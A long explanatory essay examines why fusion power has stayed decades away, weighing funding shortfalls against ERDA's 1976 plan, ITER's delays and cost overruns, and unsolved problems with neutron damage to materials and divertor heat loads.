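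Even so, the result undermines the main reason for abandoning stellarators. Artsimovich said in 1969 that nobody should turn the stellarator's poor confinement into "a law of nature", and he was right. Princeton's decision to give up Model C for a tokamak still looks sound. Designers found the intricate coil shapes of Wendelstein 7-X by computer optimisation, which nobody could have done in 1969, and German laboratories kept the option open by building smaller stellarators through the tokamak years. Closing MFTF-B before its first experiment is harder to defend on scientific grounds, because most of the construction money had already been spent and the results would have been new.

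Defenders of the tokamak conclude that an outside team with its own instrument can settle which approach is ahead. The Culham team did so in a few months, after three years of argument. Critics reply that being ahead on temperature and confinement does not make an approach a good power plant. Wurzel and Hsu, whose charts put tokamaks and lasers ahead, agree with the critics. They point out that most private fusion companies have chosen approaches with weaker results so far, because they expect those designs to be cheaper to build and easier for the public to accept.

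## The case that fusion lacked money

Livermore lost its mirror machine in 1986 when the government could no longer afford several approaches at once. Many fusion researchers think a shortage of money also explains most of the missed dates. Six of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the best-known version of this argument in 2012, in Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*. They wrote that a working plant was "about $80-billion away", counting spending worldwide. At the budgets of the time, about $2 billion a year, that meant about 40 years. On this view, the wait is the remaining cost divided by the annual budget, so halving the budget doubles the wait.

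The six had a stake in the question, since the government was proposing to close the tokamak they worked on, and they asked readers to write to Congress. They also conceded that even huge sums would be unlikely to produce a reactor in under a decade, because too many test machines have to be built first.

### The 1976 plan

People who argue that fusion lacked money relied mainly on a plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy. Robert Hirsch, who then ran the fusion programme, started work on the plan in December 1975 and asked Stephen Dean to prepare it. In Idea Machines' *Fusion, Planning, Programs, and Politics with Stephen Dean*, Dean recalls Hirsch reasoning that others in government controlled the need for fusion, the intent and the funding, so the plan had to offer several paths. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement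 Program Plan* (1976) sets out five paths, which it calls Logics.

| Path | How the government would fund it | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| Logic II | New projects wait for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
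| Logic IV | Many problems tackled in parallel | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request granted at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower plans in this table do not cost less overall. Laboratories cost money to run every year, so operations cost $10.1 billion under the slower Logic II and only $8.3 billion under Logic IV. Logic V costs the most because it requires many more competing machines to be built at once. But governments set budgets a year at a time. In 1979 the Department of Energy told Congress that a plant in 1995 and one in 2000 would cost about the same in total, but that the earlier date would require more than $1 billion in some years and the later one no more than $700 million in any year. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, thinks those high annual sums were probably the main reason officials did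 not choose the faster schedule.

ERDA also made every date depend on results. For a tokamak under Logic III, it gave 1995 on optimistic assumptions about physics and engineering, 1998 on its reference assumptions and 2005 on pessimistic ones. If a review in 1979 went badly enough, the programme would be reconsidered in 1982, and ERDA gave no date for that case.

### The "fusion never" chart

Most people know the plan from a later chart posted by the MIT researchers. The chart is "based on" the plan, with costs converted to 2012 dollars. It shows four funding paths that lead to a reactor, a fifth that never does, and a black line for actual US spending. The fifth path is now known as "fusion never", and people credit the phrase to ERDA. For example, the geology blog all-geo repeats a claim that the 1976 report projected practical fusion by 1990 for $9 billion a year and "Fusion Never" for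 $1 billion.

ERDA was less definite than the chart. It wrote that at the pace of Logic I a practical system "might never be built", and a few pages later that this path would put a demonstration reactor "far out in time". It plotted annual budgets for all five paths, but it left Logic I out of its detailed cost tables and did not name a sum below which fusion was impossible. The chart's $9 billion also looks too high, since Logic V averages about $1.5 billion a year in 1978 dollars, or roughly $5 billion in 2012 dollars. More importantly, the chart leaves out the effect of physics and engineering results, so each budget seems to guarantee a date.

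### What the United States spent

Rowberg's history for the Congressional Research Service lists what Congress appropriated each year. Converted to 1978 dollars, it can be set beside the plan:

| Fiscal year | Actual ($ million) | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 325 | 303 | 410 |
| 1982 | 322 | 403 | 755 |
| 1986 | 231 | 506 | 794 |
| 1990 | 173 | 613 | 746 |
| 1995 | 168 | 600 | 1,041 |
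| 1998 | 99 | 683 | 654 |

Funding for magnetic fusion began slightly above the Logic II plan, stayed level while the plan called for growth, and shrank from the mid-1980s. From 1978 to 1998 the United States spent about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29 per cent of the cost of Logic III. At the 1998 rate, spending the rest would have taken another 110 years. These figures exclude inertial fusion, for which PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists $131 million in 1978.

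ERDA's plan for tokamaks had four steps after the machines already under construction: TFTR, an ignition test reactor, an experimental power reactor and the demonstration plant. The United States built only TFTR. In 1988 Congress refused construction money for the Compact Ignition Torus, which would have served as the second step, citing budget constraints, and the Department of Energy later cancelled the project. According to AIP, the Tokamak Physics Experiment, designed to hold a plasma in a steady state, ended in fiscal year 1996 after Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third. TFTR closed in 1997, and Congress withdrew the United States from ITER the next year.

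This history supports the argument in two ways. First, 1970s budgets produced the tokamaks that set the records of the 1990s, and the record stopped rising when those machines had no successors. Second, the 1980 law that set a goal of a demonstration plant by 2000 depended on funding that never arrived. Nuclear News (2002) notes that President Carter signed it just as the energy crisis was ending and that its provisions "were never implemented". It is therefore harsh to count that date as a failed forecast.

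The shortfall in spending cannot explain the whole delay, however. If a government funds a fraction f of the planned work each year, the target date moves back by 1 − f years per year, so even a budget of zero delays it by only one year per year. Between 1980 and 1991 the United States spent about a third of what Logic III required. That shortfall would have delayed the plant by eight years, but the official date moved back by 25. Planners must also have expected smaller budgets in future or found more work to do.

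The estimated cost of achieving fusion also seems to have risen. Logic III's $15.5 billion is roughly $50 billion in 2012 dollars. After more than three decades of further spending, the MIT researchers estimated that another $80 billion was needed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the MIT figure was a round number for the whole world, where countries duplicate each other's work, while ERDA's was for one country. But if fusion had required a fixed amount of money, the amount remaining should have fallen. Merriman (2015), in *Examination of the United States domestic fusion program*, an MIT undergraduate thesis, blames both technological and economic setbacks. The thesis supervisor, Dennis Whyte, was one of the six MIT researchers.

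### Whether the physics was ready

The plan predicted the physics of its first step, TFTR, well, but its date was much too early. ERDA wanted TFTR to reach a product of density and confinement time of at least 10¹³ seconds per cubic centimetre, and Wurzel and Hsu's figures for its record shot imply about 1.8 × 10¹³. ERDA expected TFTR to start in 1981, but its high-power D-T shots came in 1994, even though Congress paid for this step, the only one it funded.

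The later steps relied on extrapolation. In 1976 tokamak electrons had reached only 1 to 2 keV, and ERDA acknowledged that theory predicted a significant change in how heat escapes above that range. Experimenters were heating plasmas with beams of about 0.3 MW, and a reactor might need 100 MW. They later learned that a tokamak loses heat faster when it is heated more strongly. Going from TFTR's planned 20 MW to 100 MW would cut confinement time by two thirds if nothing else changed, according to the formula ITER's designers used. Making up for this through size alone would require a machine about 1.7 times as wide, with five times the volume.

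In 1982 the Garching team discovered better confinement, which recovered part of this loss, but nobody could have planned for that in 1976. The MIT researchers say it took years of experiments to show that turbulence is often the main cause of the leak, and in 2012 physicists were still checking the computer models that predict it. Logic III would have committed the government to an ignition machine in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to start. That year GAO, the auditor for Congress, warned that it was premature to assume that all the problems had been identified.

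Full funding would most likely have produced an ignition machine in the late 1980s that fell short of ignition, followed by a bigger one. That would still have been useful, because physicists would have learned decades sooner how a plasma behaves when fusion supplies most of its heat. But even with a generous budget, the demonstration plant would probably not have been ready by 1998. ERDA allowed only $1.2 billion to build it, about $3 billion in 2000 dollars, and ITER has cost several times as much without any equipment to generate electricity.

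### Whether money would have bought materials data

The argument that fusion lacked money is stronger for materials research. A machine that fires a beam of tritium at a deuterium target makes the same 14 MeV neutrons as a fusion plant, so researchers can test materials without waiting for a better plasma. ERDA planned such a machine, the $25.4 million Intense Neutron Source, at Los Alamos for 1981, partly to see how long reactor walls would last. In 2012 the MIT researchers still listed wall materials as an unsolved problem, and the international facility meant to test them was still only planned.

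ERDA's five-year plan, however, gave only about 7 per cent of operating funds to reactor materials, which it set out to "develop (or invent)". A $500 million engineering test reactor would have opened in 1988, three years before work began on the demonstration plant. With more money, researchers would have found out much sooner which materials failed, but they might still have found none that passed.

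Robert Bussard, an official in the fusion programme in the early 1970s, doubted that a larger budget would have gone to the right things. In a letter reproduced in Bowery (2017), he called the large-tokamak effort "a defense-of-budget program". He wrote that the founders had raised the total budget so they could set aside 20 per cent for ideas the main laboratories would not try, and that their successors thought the big programme was the real one. Bussard later promoted a rival design, so his account is partisan, but it identifies an unstated assumption in the chart that each extra dollar would have gone to the next necessary step.

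### Why the budget fell

At first Congress gave fusion more money than the White House requested. It did so in both 1975 and 1976, according to *Starpower*, a 1987 study by the Office of Technology Assessment. When officials said in 1976 that a demonstration plant could be ready no earlier than 2005 to 2010, the congressional committee responsible for fusion called the delay "unacceptable" and added money.

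One of two competing explanations for the fall in fusion funding is that oil became cheap. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation’s needs?* reports that the whole federal budget for energy technology fell by 81 per cent in constant dollars, from about $9.9 billion in 1978 to $1.9 billion in 1998. Fusion's budget fell slightly less, by 70 per cent, so Congress can't have been singling it out for poor results.

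The other explanation is that Congress was disappointed with fusion, and the timing gives it some support. The Reagan administration's first budget cut the request for renewable energy by almost two thirds but raised the request for fusion. Fusion's steep decline came after 1984, when a House committee expressed concern that the department was saying practical power was 40 to 50 years off. Rowberg thinks that both the easing of the energy crisis and the longer wait mattered. Congress was disappointed by the wait rather than by the experiments, since MIT's Alcator C set a plasma record in 1984. The wait was long partly because Congress had not funded the work needed to meet an earlier date.

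Fumento takes the oil explanation further and argues that nobody has urgently needed fusion. If that is right, fusion lacked money because governments preferred cheaper benefits that would come sooner, and they would probably make the same choice about any equally distant goal.

### Steadier money abroad

By 2000 the European and Japanese fusion programmes were considerably larger than the American one, and each had a tokamak that cost more than a billion dollars. Both got further than the American programme. Europe's JET achieved a best scientific gain about twice that of the American TFTR, and ran for 26 years after TFTR closed. But neither the European nor the Japanese programme reached a gain of one with D-T fuel or built a demonstration plant.

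This is only a partial test, because no country ever funded anything like Logic III on its own, though the world may have come close. ERDA estimated in 1976 that the United States did about a third of the world's fusion research. Tripling American spending from 1978 to 1998 gives a world total of about $2 billion a year in 2012 dollars, the same as the MIT researchers' figure for 2012. At that rate, the world would have spent Logic III's $50 billion by about 2003. It built three large tokamaks of the same generation, TFTR, JET and JT-60, but no ignition machine. This rough estimate suggests that total spending mattered less than whether anyone spent the money on the next step.

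### What the new money can test

The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) puts the main American public budget for fusion at $790 million in 2025, little more than half the 1978 level after inflation. Private companies raised another $2.2 billion that year. The combined total of about $3 billion is close to Logic III's average of about $3.4 billion a year in today's money.

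If funding determines when fusion arrives, today's larger budgets should produce demonstration plants much sooner than the budgets of the 1990s would have. A programme that stalls despite ten or fifteen years of good funding would count heavily against the argument. Chinese state spending may be a clearer test than private investment, which is split among competing designs, because a government can fund neutron sources and fuel-breeding experiments that no single company would profit from. Neither test can establish whether ERDA's Logic III plan would have delivered a plant in 1998. Today's builders have stronger magnets, far better computers and fifty more years of plasma data than ERDA had, so a plant in the 2030s could result as much from these advances as from the money.

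## The case that the megaproject caused the delay

No country built the ignition test machine that ERDA had planned to follow TFTR. From the late 1980s, most governments relied on one international tokamak, ITER, for the next big step. Critics argue that, as a result, ordinary problems at a single construction site delayed the whole field. Europe's plans for a demonstration plant depend on ITER's results, and ITER is now due to start operating 18 years later than its members originally planned.

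### What ITER is for

ITER is an experiment on the scale of a power station. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives the project's central goal as 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a scientific gain of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds. At that gain, the helium nuclei produced by fusion would heat the plasma with 100 MW, twice the external heating, and no tokamak has come close to that. ITER must also show that all the systems of an industrial-scale machine work together, and later run in a steady state at a gain of at least 5.

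ITER will not generate electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), it may need about 300 MW of electricity on top of the plasma heating. A steam plant that converted 40 per cent of ITER's heat to electricity could supply about 220 MW, so even with turbines ITER would use more power than it made.

The machine has nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing tokamaks. The coils that produce its main magnetic field weigh more than 6,000 tonnes and store 41 billion joules, almost 40 times as much energy as the previous record holder, a magnet at the CERN physics laboratory.

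### From the Geneva summit to the agreement

Governments first tried a looser collaboration. Teams met in Vienna a few times a year to plan a reactor called INTOR, which never reached the design stage (ITER, 2025). In November 1985, at their first meeting, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion. Fusion cooperation was the last item in their long joint statement, and by ITER's own account it appealed to both leaders as a way to show they wanted to ease Cold War tensions. INTOR became part of ITER in 1987.

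In 1998 the engineers completed a design for a 1,500 MW machine that was meant to ignite, meaning that fusion heating would exceed all losses. It would have cost about $6 billion in 1989 prices. The members objected to the price, and the United States left. The 2001 design cut the fusion power to 500 MW and the radius of the ring from about 8 metres to 6. It replaced the goal of ignition with a gain of 10, and was supposed to cost about half as much.

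Europe and Japan argued until June 2005 over which of them should host ITER. Europe, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which had rejoined, signed the agreement in November 2006. That was 21 years after the 1985 summit, a longer period than the 18 years by which first operation has slipped since the signing. Any large tokamak would have needed some of that time for design work, but a national project would not have lost years to a dispute over the host country.

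### Three baselines

A baseline is an official plan that fixes a project's scope, schedule and cost. ITER has had three main baselines, with smaller revisions in between.

| Baseline | First operation | D-T operation | Years to first operation | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | About 2020 | 10 | €5.9 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 9 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 10 | €5 billion more |

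The first two costs come from *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026), and the 2016 dates come from *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (Nuclear News, 2024). There is no official total for 2024. Physics World reports that Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, put the extra cost of the delay at €5 billion but would not give an overall figure, because members supply so much of the machine as parts.

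ITER's planned date for first operation slipped nine years between 2006 and 2016 and another nine between 2016 and 2024. That is 18 years of delay in 18 years, a slip rate of 1, which makes ITER a perpetually receding goal in the strict sense on this milestone. World Nuclear News gives the original date as 2018, which would lower the rate to about 0.9.

However, the first-plasma milestone changed between the two plans. The first plasma planned for 2025 was a brief test in hydrogen at 100,000 amperes, less than 1 per cent of the full current, in a machine that still lacked major parts. The 2034 start is with a more complete machine and will be followed by 27 months of research. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* reports that ITER considers the two starting dates not directly comparable. The date for full current slipped only from 2033 to 2036. D-T operation is the better measure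 of delay because it means the same thing in both plans. Its date moved four years in eight, a slip rate of 0.5, and its horizon shrank from 19 years to 15. At that rate, D-T operation would start in about 2054, although a single revision is a weak basis for extrapolation.

The headline goal, a gain of 10, is later still. Barabaschi (2025) dates it to 2044 in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*.

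### Why the dates moved

Becoulet, who presented the new plan for ITER, listed as causes of the delay late deliveries, poor quality, issues with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. None of these is a failure of plasma physics, which ITER has not yet been able to test.

The late deliveries are due in large part to the way members contribute. Each has an agency that orders components from its own industry and ships them to France. For the divertor, the armoured floor of the vessel that takes the most intense heat, Japan makes the outer targets, Russia the domes, and Europe the inner targets and the bodies. A Chinese group assembles these parts before they go to France. Korea agreed to make two of the nine steel sectors of the vacuum vessel, and in 2016 it took over two more that had been assigned to Europe. Korea delivered its last sector in November 2024. Europe's last arrived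 in autumn 2026, after 16 years of work, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The 2016 plan had called for a plasma in December 2025, months before the last sector reached the site.

Even the parts of ITER that went well took far longer than first planned. Production of the superconducting magnets took about 17 years and ended in 2025, nine years after the project was first supposed to start.

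Some components arrived with faults. Several vessel sectors were the wrong shape along the bevelled edges where welders have to join them. Repair teams added metal by welding, much of it by hand, and then cut it back with portable milling machines that ITER had to develop. Inspectors also found three leaks in the thermal shields, the cooled panels that protect the magnets from heat, and traced them to corrosion that had cracked the cooling pipes. Removing the cracks was impractical, so ITER replaced the pipes completely. Assembly of the core restarted only in September 2024.

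In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER begin welding the vessel's sectors together until ITER answered questions about the misshapen edges, the radiation shielding and the weight on the building's base. Barabaschi describes a long effort to win back the regulator's trust. In late 2025 ITER still had to submit a safety file on the vessel, due in 2026, before it could get permission to weld. ITER (2026) reports that the regulator has agreed to exempt the vessel from rules written for ordinary pressure equipment, which should save time and money.

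The pandemic shut factories and held up shipping and inspections, but it explains only a small part of the problem. ITER had made clear by October 2020, about seven months into the pandemic, that it would miss the 2025 date, and seven months of disruption do not explain a nine-year delay. The effect on cost was also small. Europe's ITER agency estimates that supply problems from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine together added €246 million in 2008 prices. Even if prices had doubled since 2008, that would be less than 2 per cent of what Europe now expects to pay.

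ITER also changed its design, replacing beryllium with tungsten as the material facing the plasma. Beryllium is toxic, wears away quickly and traps tritium, and designers of later reactors had already chosen tungsten. But a plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium before it radiates away too much heat, so the members have to supply 48 more gyrotrons, the devices that heat the plasma with microwaves. More than half of the blocks behind the wall were already finished, so the designers had to adjust the thickness of the new panels to fit them. The switch to tungsten will make ITER's results more useful to later reactors, and in that respect it was worth some delay.

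According to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*, Barabaschi admitted that planners could have foreseen some of the manufacturing and assembly problems "a little bit better". The European Parliament's budget-control committee had already voted unanimously in April 2016 against signing off the ITER accounts, citing overruns, delays and mismanagement, according to EU Reporter's *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project* (2016). Barabaschi's 2025 paper concedes that organisational complexity and political constraints "contributed substantially" to the overruns, and that building and running such a machine can cost nearly ten times what would be desirable for widespread use.

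### The European bill

Europe pays about 45 per cent of the construction costs, so its accounts are the best public source on them. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* put the cost of meeting Europe's obligations at €25.8 billion, up €4.2 billion in a year after adjusting for inflation, mainly because of the new baseline.

Europe's share of the cost, €25.8 billion, now exceeds the roughly €25 billion that the table implies for the whole machine. If that share were 45 per cent of the total, the total would be about €57 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the other members pay European prices for their parts and that Europe's whole bill is for construction. Even so, these figures mean that nobody outside the project can say what ITER costs to within a factor of two.

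The auditors also point to a legal problem. The ITER agreement ends in 2042, two years before the machine is due to reach a gain of 10. The members can extend it by ten years, to 2052, but the new plan runs to 2059. A French decree also requires the reactor to be in operation before April 2037 unless France grants more time. ITER's schedule meets that deadline by about three years, or by about two if research starts in 2035, as the auditors read the schedule. When the auditors reported, the ITER Council, which represents the members, had endorsed the new baseline as a working plan but had not formally adopted it.

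### How unusual the overrun is

Very large projects usually run late and over budget, whatever they are building. Bent Flyvbjerg's database, which has grown to more than 16,000 projects, is the standard source on this. In *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book that he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, only 8.5 per cent of the projects met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun, after inflation, depends heavily on what people are building:

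| Type of project | Average overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more | Average overrun of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% | 427% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

ITER's estimated cost rose from €5.9 billion to about €25 billion. Consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly 45 per cent between 2006 and 2024, so the real overrun is a little under 200 per cent. This is well above the average for nuclear power stations but typical of the half with the larger overruns. The €57 billion figure would put the overrun nearer 570 per cent, which is extreme even for nuclear waste storage. The published accounts are not enough to tell whether ITER's overrun is ordinary for a bad nuclear project or very unusual.

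Flamanville 3, a fission reactor in Normandy, is a useful comparison for ITER because it had the same regulator and was under construction in the same years. Work began in 2007 and was due to finish in 2012. EDF, the French power company, connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the original cost, partly because the regulator made it redo faulty welds. EDF had decades of experience with dozens of fission reactors. If it could still be twelve years late with a familiar technology, most of ITER's 18-year delay can be explained without fusion physics.

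But some of ITER's problems are specific to it. A power company has one owner and can move work away from a supplier who falls behind, whereas ITER needs its members to agree first, as they did for the two vessel sectors. France also had other reactors to use while Flamanville was late, but there is no other machine of ITER's kind to do its experiments. An overrun that would be unremarkable elsewhere in the nuclear industry therefore delays every programme that has chosen to wait for ITER's results. This seems to be the critics' strongest point, and it is an objection to relying on a single machine more than to how ITER's managers have run it.

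Politics explains only part of the machine's size. A tokamak with conventional superconducting magnets has to be large to hold its heat well enough, and Barabaschi adds that a smaller machine would concentrate more heat on each square metre of wall. He also doubts that compact designs will be cheap, because changing one part of a tightly packed system forces many other changes.

### Where construction stood in late 2026

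ITER's assembly has recently gone much better. Its ring consists of nine sector modules, each combining a piece of the vessel with its thermal shield and two magnet coils. Crews lowered the first two into the pit in April and June 2025, the third in November 2025, and the sixth in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule. The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that it was the first to be fitted between two modules already in place, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side at the tightest points. The last two are due by the second quarter of 2027, and every large component is now on site.

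The crews have learned from repetition. Assembling and installing a module took 18 months in 2021 and about seven months by 2025. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute solar power's good record to the same kind of learning, since solar farms consist of many identical panels and builders improve as they go. Most of the remaining work at ITER offers less chance to learn this way. The next big job is to weld the nine sectors into one vessel, which the crews will do only once. *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes a plan to use twelve robots for the welding without distorting the steel ring.

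ITER's official schedule index, which compares work done with work planned, was also at least 1 in 2024 and 2025, so the project was on time or slightly ahead. But a new plan resets the index, and ITER has reported good progress before a large delay in the past. A 2017 newsletter on PPPL's website quotes the ITER Council's finding that the project had met every approved milestone for 2016 and 2017, with "strict adherence to the overall project schedule". Three years later ITER gave up on that schedule's target date. The modules are better evidence than the index because anyone can count them, but the faults of the early 2020s came to light only after factories had delivered the parts.

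### What defenders say the money bought

ITER's defenders reply that dividing the work among its members was slow but was partly meant to spread expertise. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of niobium-tin strand, the superconducting wire that its strongest magnets need. Nine suppliers in six of the member programmes raised this to as much as 100 tonnes a year and produced nearly 700 tonnes in about eight years. Companies on three continents now know how to build very large superconducting magnets. If one country had ordered everything from one supplier, it might have finished sooner, but far fewer firms would have gained this knowledge.

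ITER also shares what it learns, including with private fusion companies. It has released its plasma simulation software as open source, and it planned to publish the first volume of a design handbook by the end of 2025. Its dealings with the French regulator should spare the next applicant from having to argue from scratch that a fusion machine differs from a fission reactor.

These benefits are real, but they are hard to value, and most of the claims about them come from ITER itself. Some may also become outdated quickly. SPARC, the private tokamak, uses a newer superconductor, so it gains little from the expanded supply of niobium-tin. The companies' experience with welding, inspection and tight tolerances in huge steel parts should stay useful for longer, because anyone who builds a large tokamak will need it. But if the aim was an early power plant, ITER is an expensive way to gain that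 experience.

### How much of the delay ITER can explain

ITER cannot explain the early misses. Bhabha's forecast for 1975, Post's for 1990, and the American goal of a demonstration plant by 2000 all predate the Geneva summit. The official American target moved back 25 years between 1980 and 1992, when ITER was at most a plan.

ITER has had a considerable effect on the later dates. The planned start of D-T operation has moved from about 2020 to 2039, so a programme that waits for ITER before it builds a plant has lost nearly two decades. But the megaproject caused that delay only if somebody would otherwise have built a comparable machine sooner. Congress refused to pay for a much smaller ignition experiment in 1988, and neither Europe nor Japan built one alone. Without ITER, several countries might have built their own machines faster, but given the budgets of the 1990s, it is more likely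 that none would have.

Even if ITER had met every date, it would not have settled when fusion could supply electricity. It would have shown whether a large plasma can keep itself hot and tested small samples of the blankets that must breed tritium. A power plant would still have needed a full-sized blanket and walls that can withstand far more neutrons than ITER will produce.

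## The case that materials and tritium are the harder half

A tokamak with an excellent plasma would still fail as a power station if its walls cracked within a year or its fuel ran out. Many fusion engineers think these problems were always harder than the plasma physics, but neither the triple product nor scientific gain measures them.

Problems with materials and tritium explain future delays better than past ones. No machine has produced enough fusion neutrons to wear out a reactor wall, so the forecasts for 1975 and 1990 failed for other reasons.

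### What neutrons do to steel

Neutrons carry four fifths of the energy from D-T fuel into the wall, where they do damage in four ways.

1. A 14 MeV neutron strikes an atom in the steel and knocks it out of its place in the crystal. That atom strikes others, which strike more. Most of them settle back into regular positions, but some leave permanent gaps and misplaced atoms, which make the steel harder and more brittle. The usual measure of the dose is displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times that neutrons have knocked each atom out of its place.
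2. Some neutrons enter an iron nucleus and drive out a helium nucleus. The main reaction needs a neutron of at least 3.7 MeV. Gilbert, Dudarev and colleagues (2013), in *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials*, calculated that iron at the front of a demonstration plant's wall would gain about 140 helium atoms per million atoms in a year at full power.
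3. Helium does not bond with the metal. It collects in cracks and at the boundaries between crystal grains, where it makes the steel swell and weakens the boundaries until the metal can break along them.
4. Neutrons also turn some atoms into radioactive ones, which is called activation. Reduced-activation steels leave out the elements that cause the most long-lived radioactivity, but even these steels contain nitrogen, which turns into carbon-14.

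How long a wall would last is very uncertain. Gilbert and colleagues estimated how much helium the grain boundaries in iron can hold before they fail, and got a lifetime of about six years at full power, up from four in their earlier work. Both figures assume grains half a micrometre across. Larger grains have less boundary area for the same volume of metal, so in this model grains ten times as wide would fail at a tenth of the helium concentration. But the model assumes that all the helium reaches a boundary, which is less likely in large grains. Even the dose in displacements per atom (dpa) is calculated, and the figure for tungsten in the same wall tripled when the team switched to newer nuclear data.

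### Doses nobody has tested

Europe's planned demonstration plant, DEMO, would expose the steel at the front of its blanket to about 15 displacements per atom (dpa) per year at full power. *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials* (Stork, Agostini et al., 2014), an assessment for the European fusion programme, uses this as a cautious figure. DEMO's first blanket would have to survive 20 dpa and its replacement 50 dpa.

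Fusion experiments have produced far smaller doses. In JET's record pulse of 69 MJ, neutrons carried about 55 MJ into roughly 200 square metres of wall. The wall would need more than 200 million such pulses to reach the 20 dpa that DEMO's first blanket is expected to withstand. Accelerators have made 14 MeV neutrons for decades, but too few to give a sample even one dpa.

Engineers have tested fusion steels extensively in fission reactors, which can deliver high doses. Fission neutrons displace atoms in much the same way as fusion neutrons, but most have only one or two MeV, too little to make helium from ordinary iron. Researchers have tried adding boron or nickel to the steel, because slow neutrons can produce helium from these elements. However, the additions change the alloy, and the boron reaction also leaves lithium behind. Another method is to fire helium ions into the steel, but the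 ions stop near the surface.

The results so far suggest a narrow safety margin for helium in steel. In one set of ion-beam tests at about 30 displacements per atom (dpa), steel began to harden further once helium exceeded 500 atoms per million. DEMO's first blanket would reach about 240 atoms per million by the end of its life. The safety factor is therefore only about two, and it is based on tests that only approximate real reactor conditions.

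Radiation also limits how a plant can make electricity. EUROFER, Europe's reference steel for the blanket, becomes too brittle when irradiated below about 325 to 350°C, and it loses strength above about 500 to 550°C. Ordinary pressurised water would keep it at 290 to 320°C, which is too cold. Helium could run hotter, but Stork and colleagues report that at the temperatures EUROFER allows, a helium-cooled DEMO would miss its target for net electricity after its pumps used about 150 MW. Stronger steels exist, and some hardened with nitrogen have lasted almost five years under load at 650°C. In 2014, however, nobody had data on how these steels behave under irradiation, and the extra nitrogen would produce more carbon-14.

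### The neutron source

Materials researchers have wanted a dedicated test machine for decades. The design they settled on, the International Fusion Materials Irradiation Facility (IFMIF), fires deuterium nuclei into flowing liquid lithium to make neutrons with roughly the energies that fusion produces. Around 2000, Sugimoto and Kinsho's *Concept of Staged Approach for International Fusion Materials Irradiation Facility* described a plan for 19 displacements per atom (dpa) a year in a volume of half a litre. The machine would have reached full power in three stages to spread the cost.

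Nobody built the planned neutron source. In 2014, *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source* proposed a weaker interim machine that could give first results by 2023. The European roadmap of 2012 required data by 2026 on steel exposed to fusion-like neutrons at 30 displacements per atom (dpa), in time for a decision in the early 2030s on DEMO, a demonstration fusion power plant.

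A reduced version, IFMIF-DONES, is now under construction at Escúzar, near Granada, Spain. It is hard to date the start of construction. World Nuclear News' *Construction of fusion materials testing facility under way* (2023) reported in October 2023 that construction had begun, but Nova Ciencia's *El Comité de Gobierno del IFMIF-Dones se reúne en Escúzar* (2026) says work on the main building started in August 2026. According to Granada es Noticia's *Arrancan en Escúzar las obras del edificio que albergará el acelerador*, crews were still preparing the ground in late September and expected to start on the structure in about two months.

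Fusion for Energy's *DONES Programme collaboration takes shape* says the DONES facility could be operational by 2034. Even at the full IFMIF rate, a sample would need more than a year and a half to reach 30 dpa, so the data due in 2026 will arrive in about 2036 at the earliest. This ten-year delay since the 2012 roadmap is a slip rate of about 0.7. Designers of any plant that opens before 2040 will have to choose most of its materials without these results.

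### Heat at the divertor

In DEMO, with 1.8 GW of fusion power, the helium nuclei and external heating put about 410 MW into the plasma, and that energy has to leave it. Magnetic fields guide much of the escaping plasma to the divertor, the armoured floor of the vessel, and concentrate it on narrow strips. Stork and colleagues give a load of up to 50 MW per square metre on these strips if nothing spreads the heat, compared with about 63 MW per square metre radiated by the surface of the Sun.

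Operators can spread the heat by adding a little gas, such as nitrogen, which radiates energy in all directions before the plasma reaches the floor. Experiments have radiated about 90 per cent of the power this way, but keeping the core well confined at the same time is difficult. Designers therefore work to a limit of 20 MW per square metre, about the most that tests of water-cooled divertor parts have reached.

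That load is hard on the armour, a few millimetres of tungsten on a copper alloy. At 20 MW per square metre, the tungsten gets about 180°C hotter with each millimetre towards the plasma. To avoid both brittleness and the worst swelling, all of it should be between about 600 and 650°C, but only a slice 0.3 mm thick can be in that range at once. Stork and colleagues conclude that, without new materials, engineers will have to accept armour that becomes brittle and swells. They estimate that it could last two years at full power if radiation does not speed up erosion.

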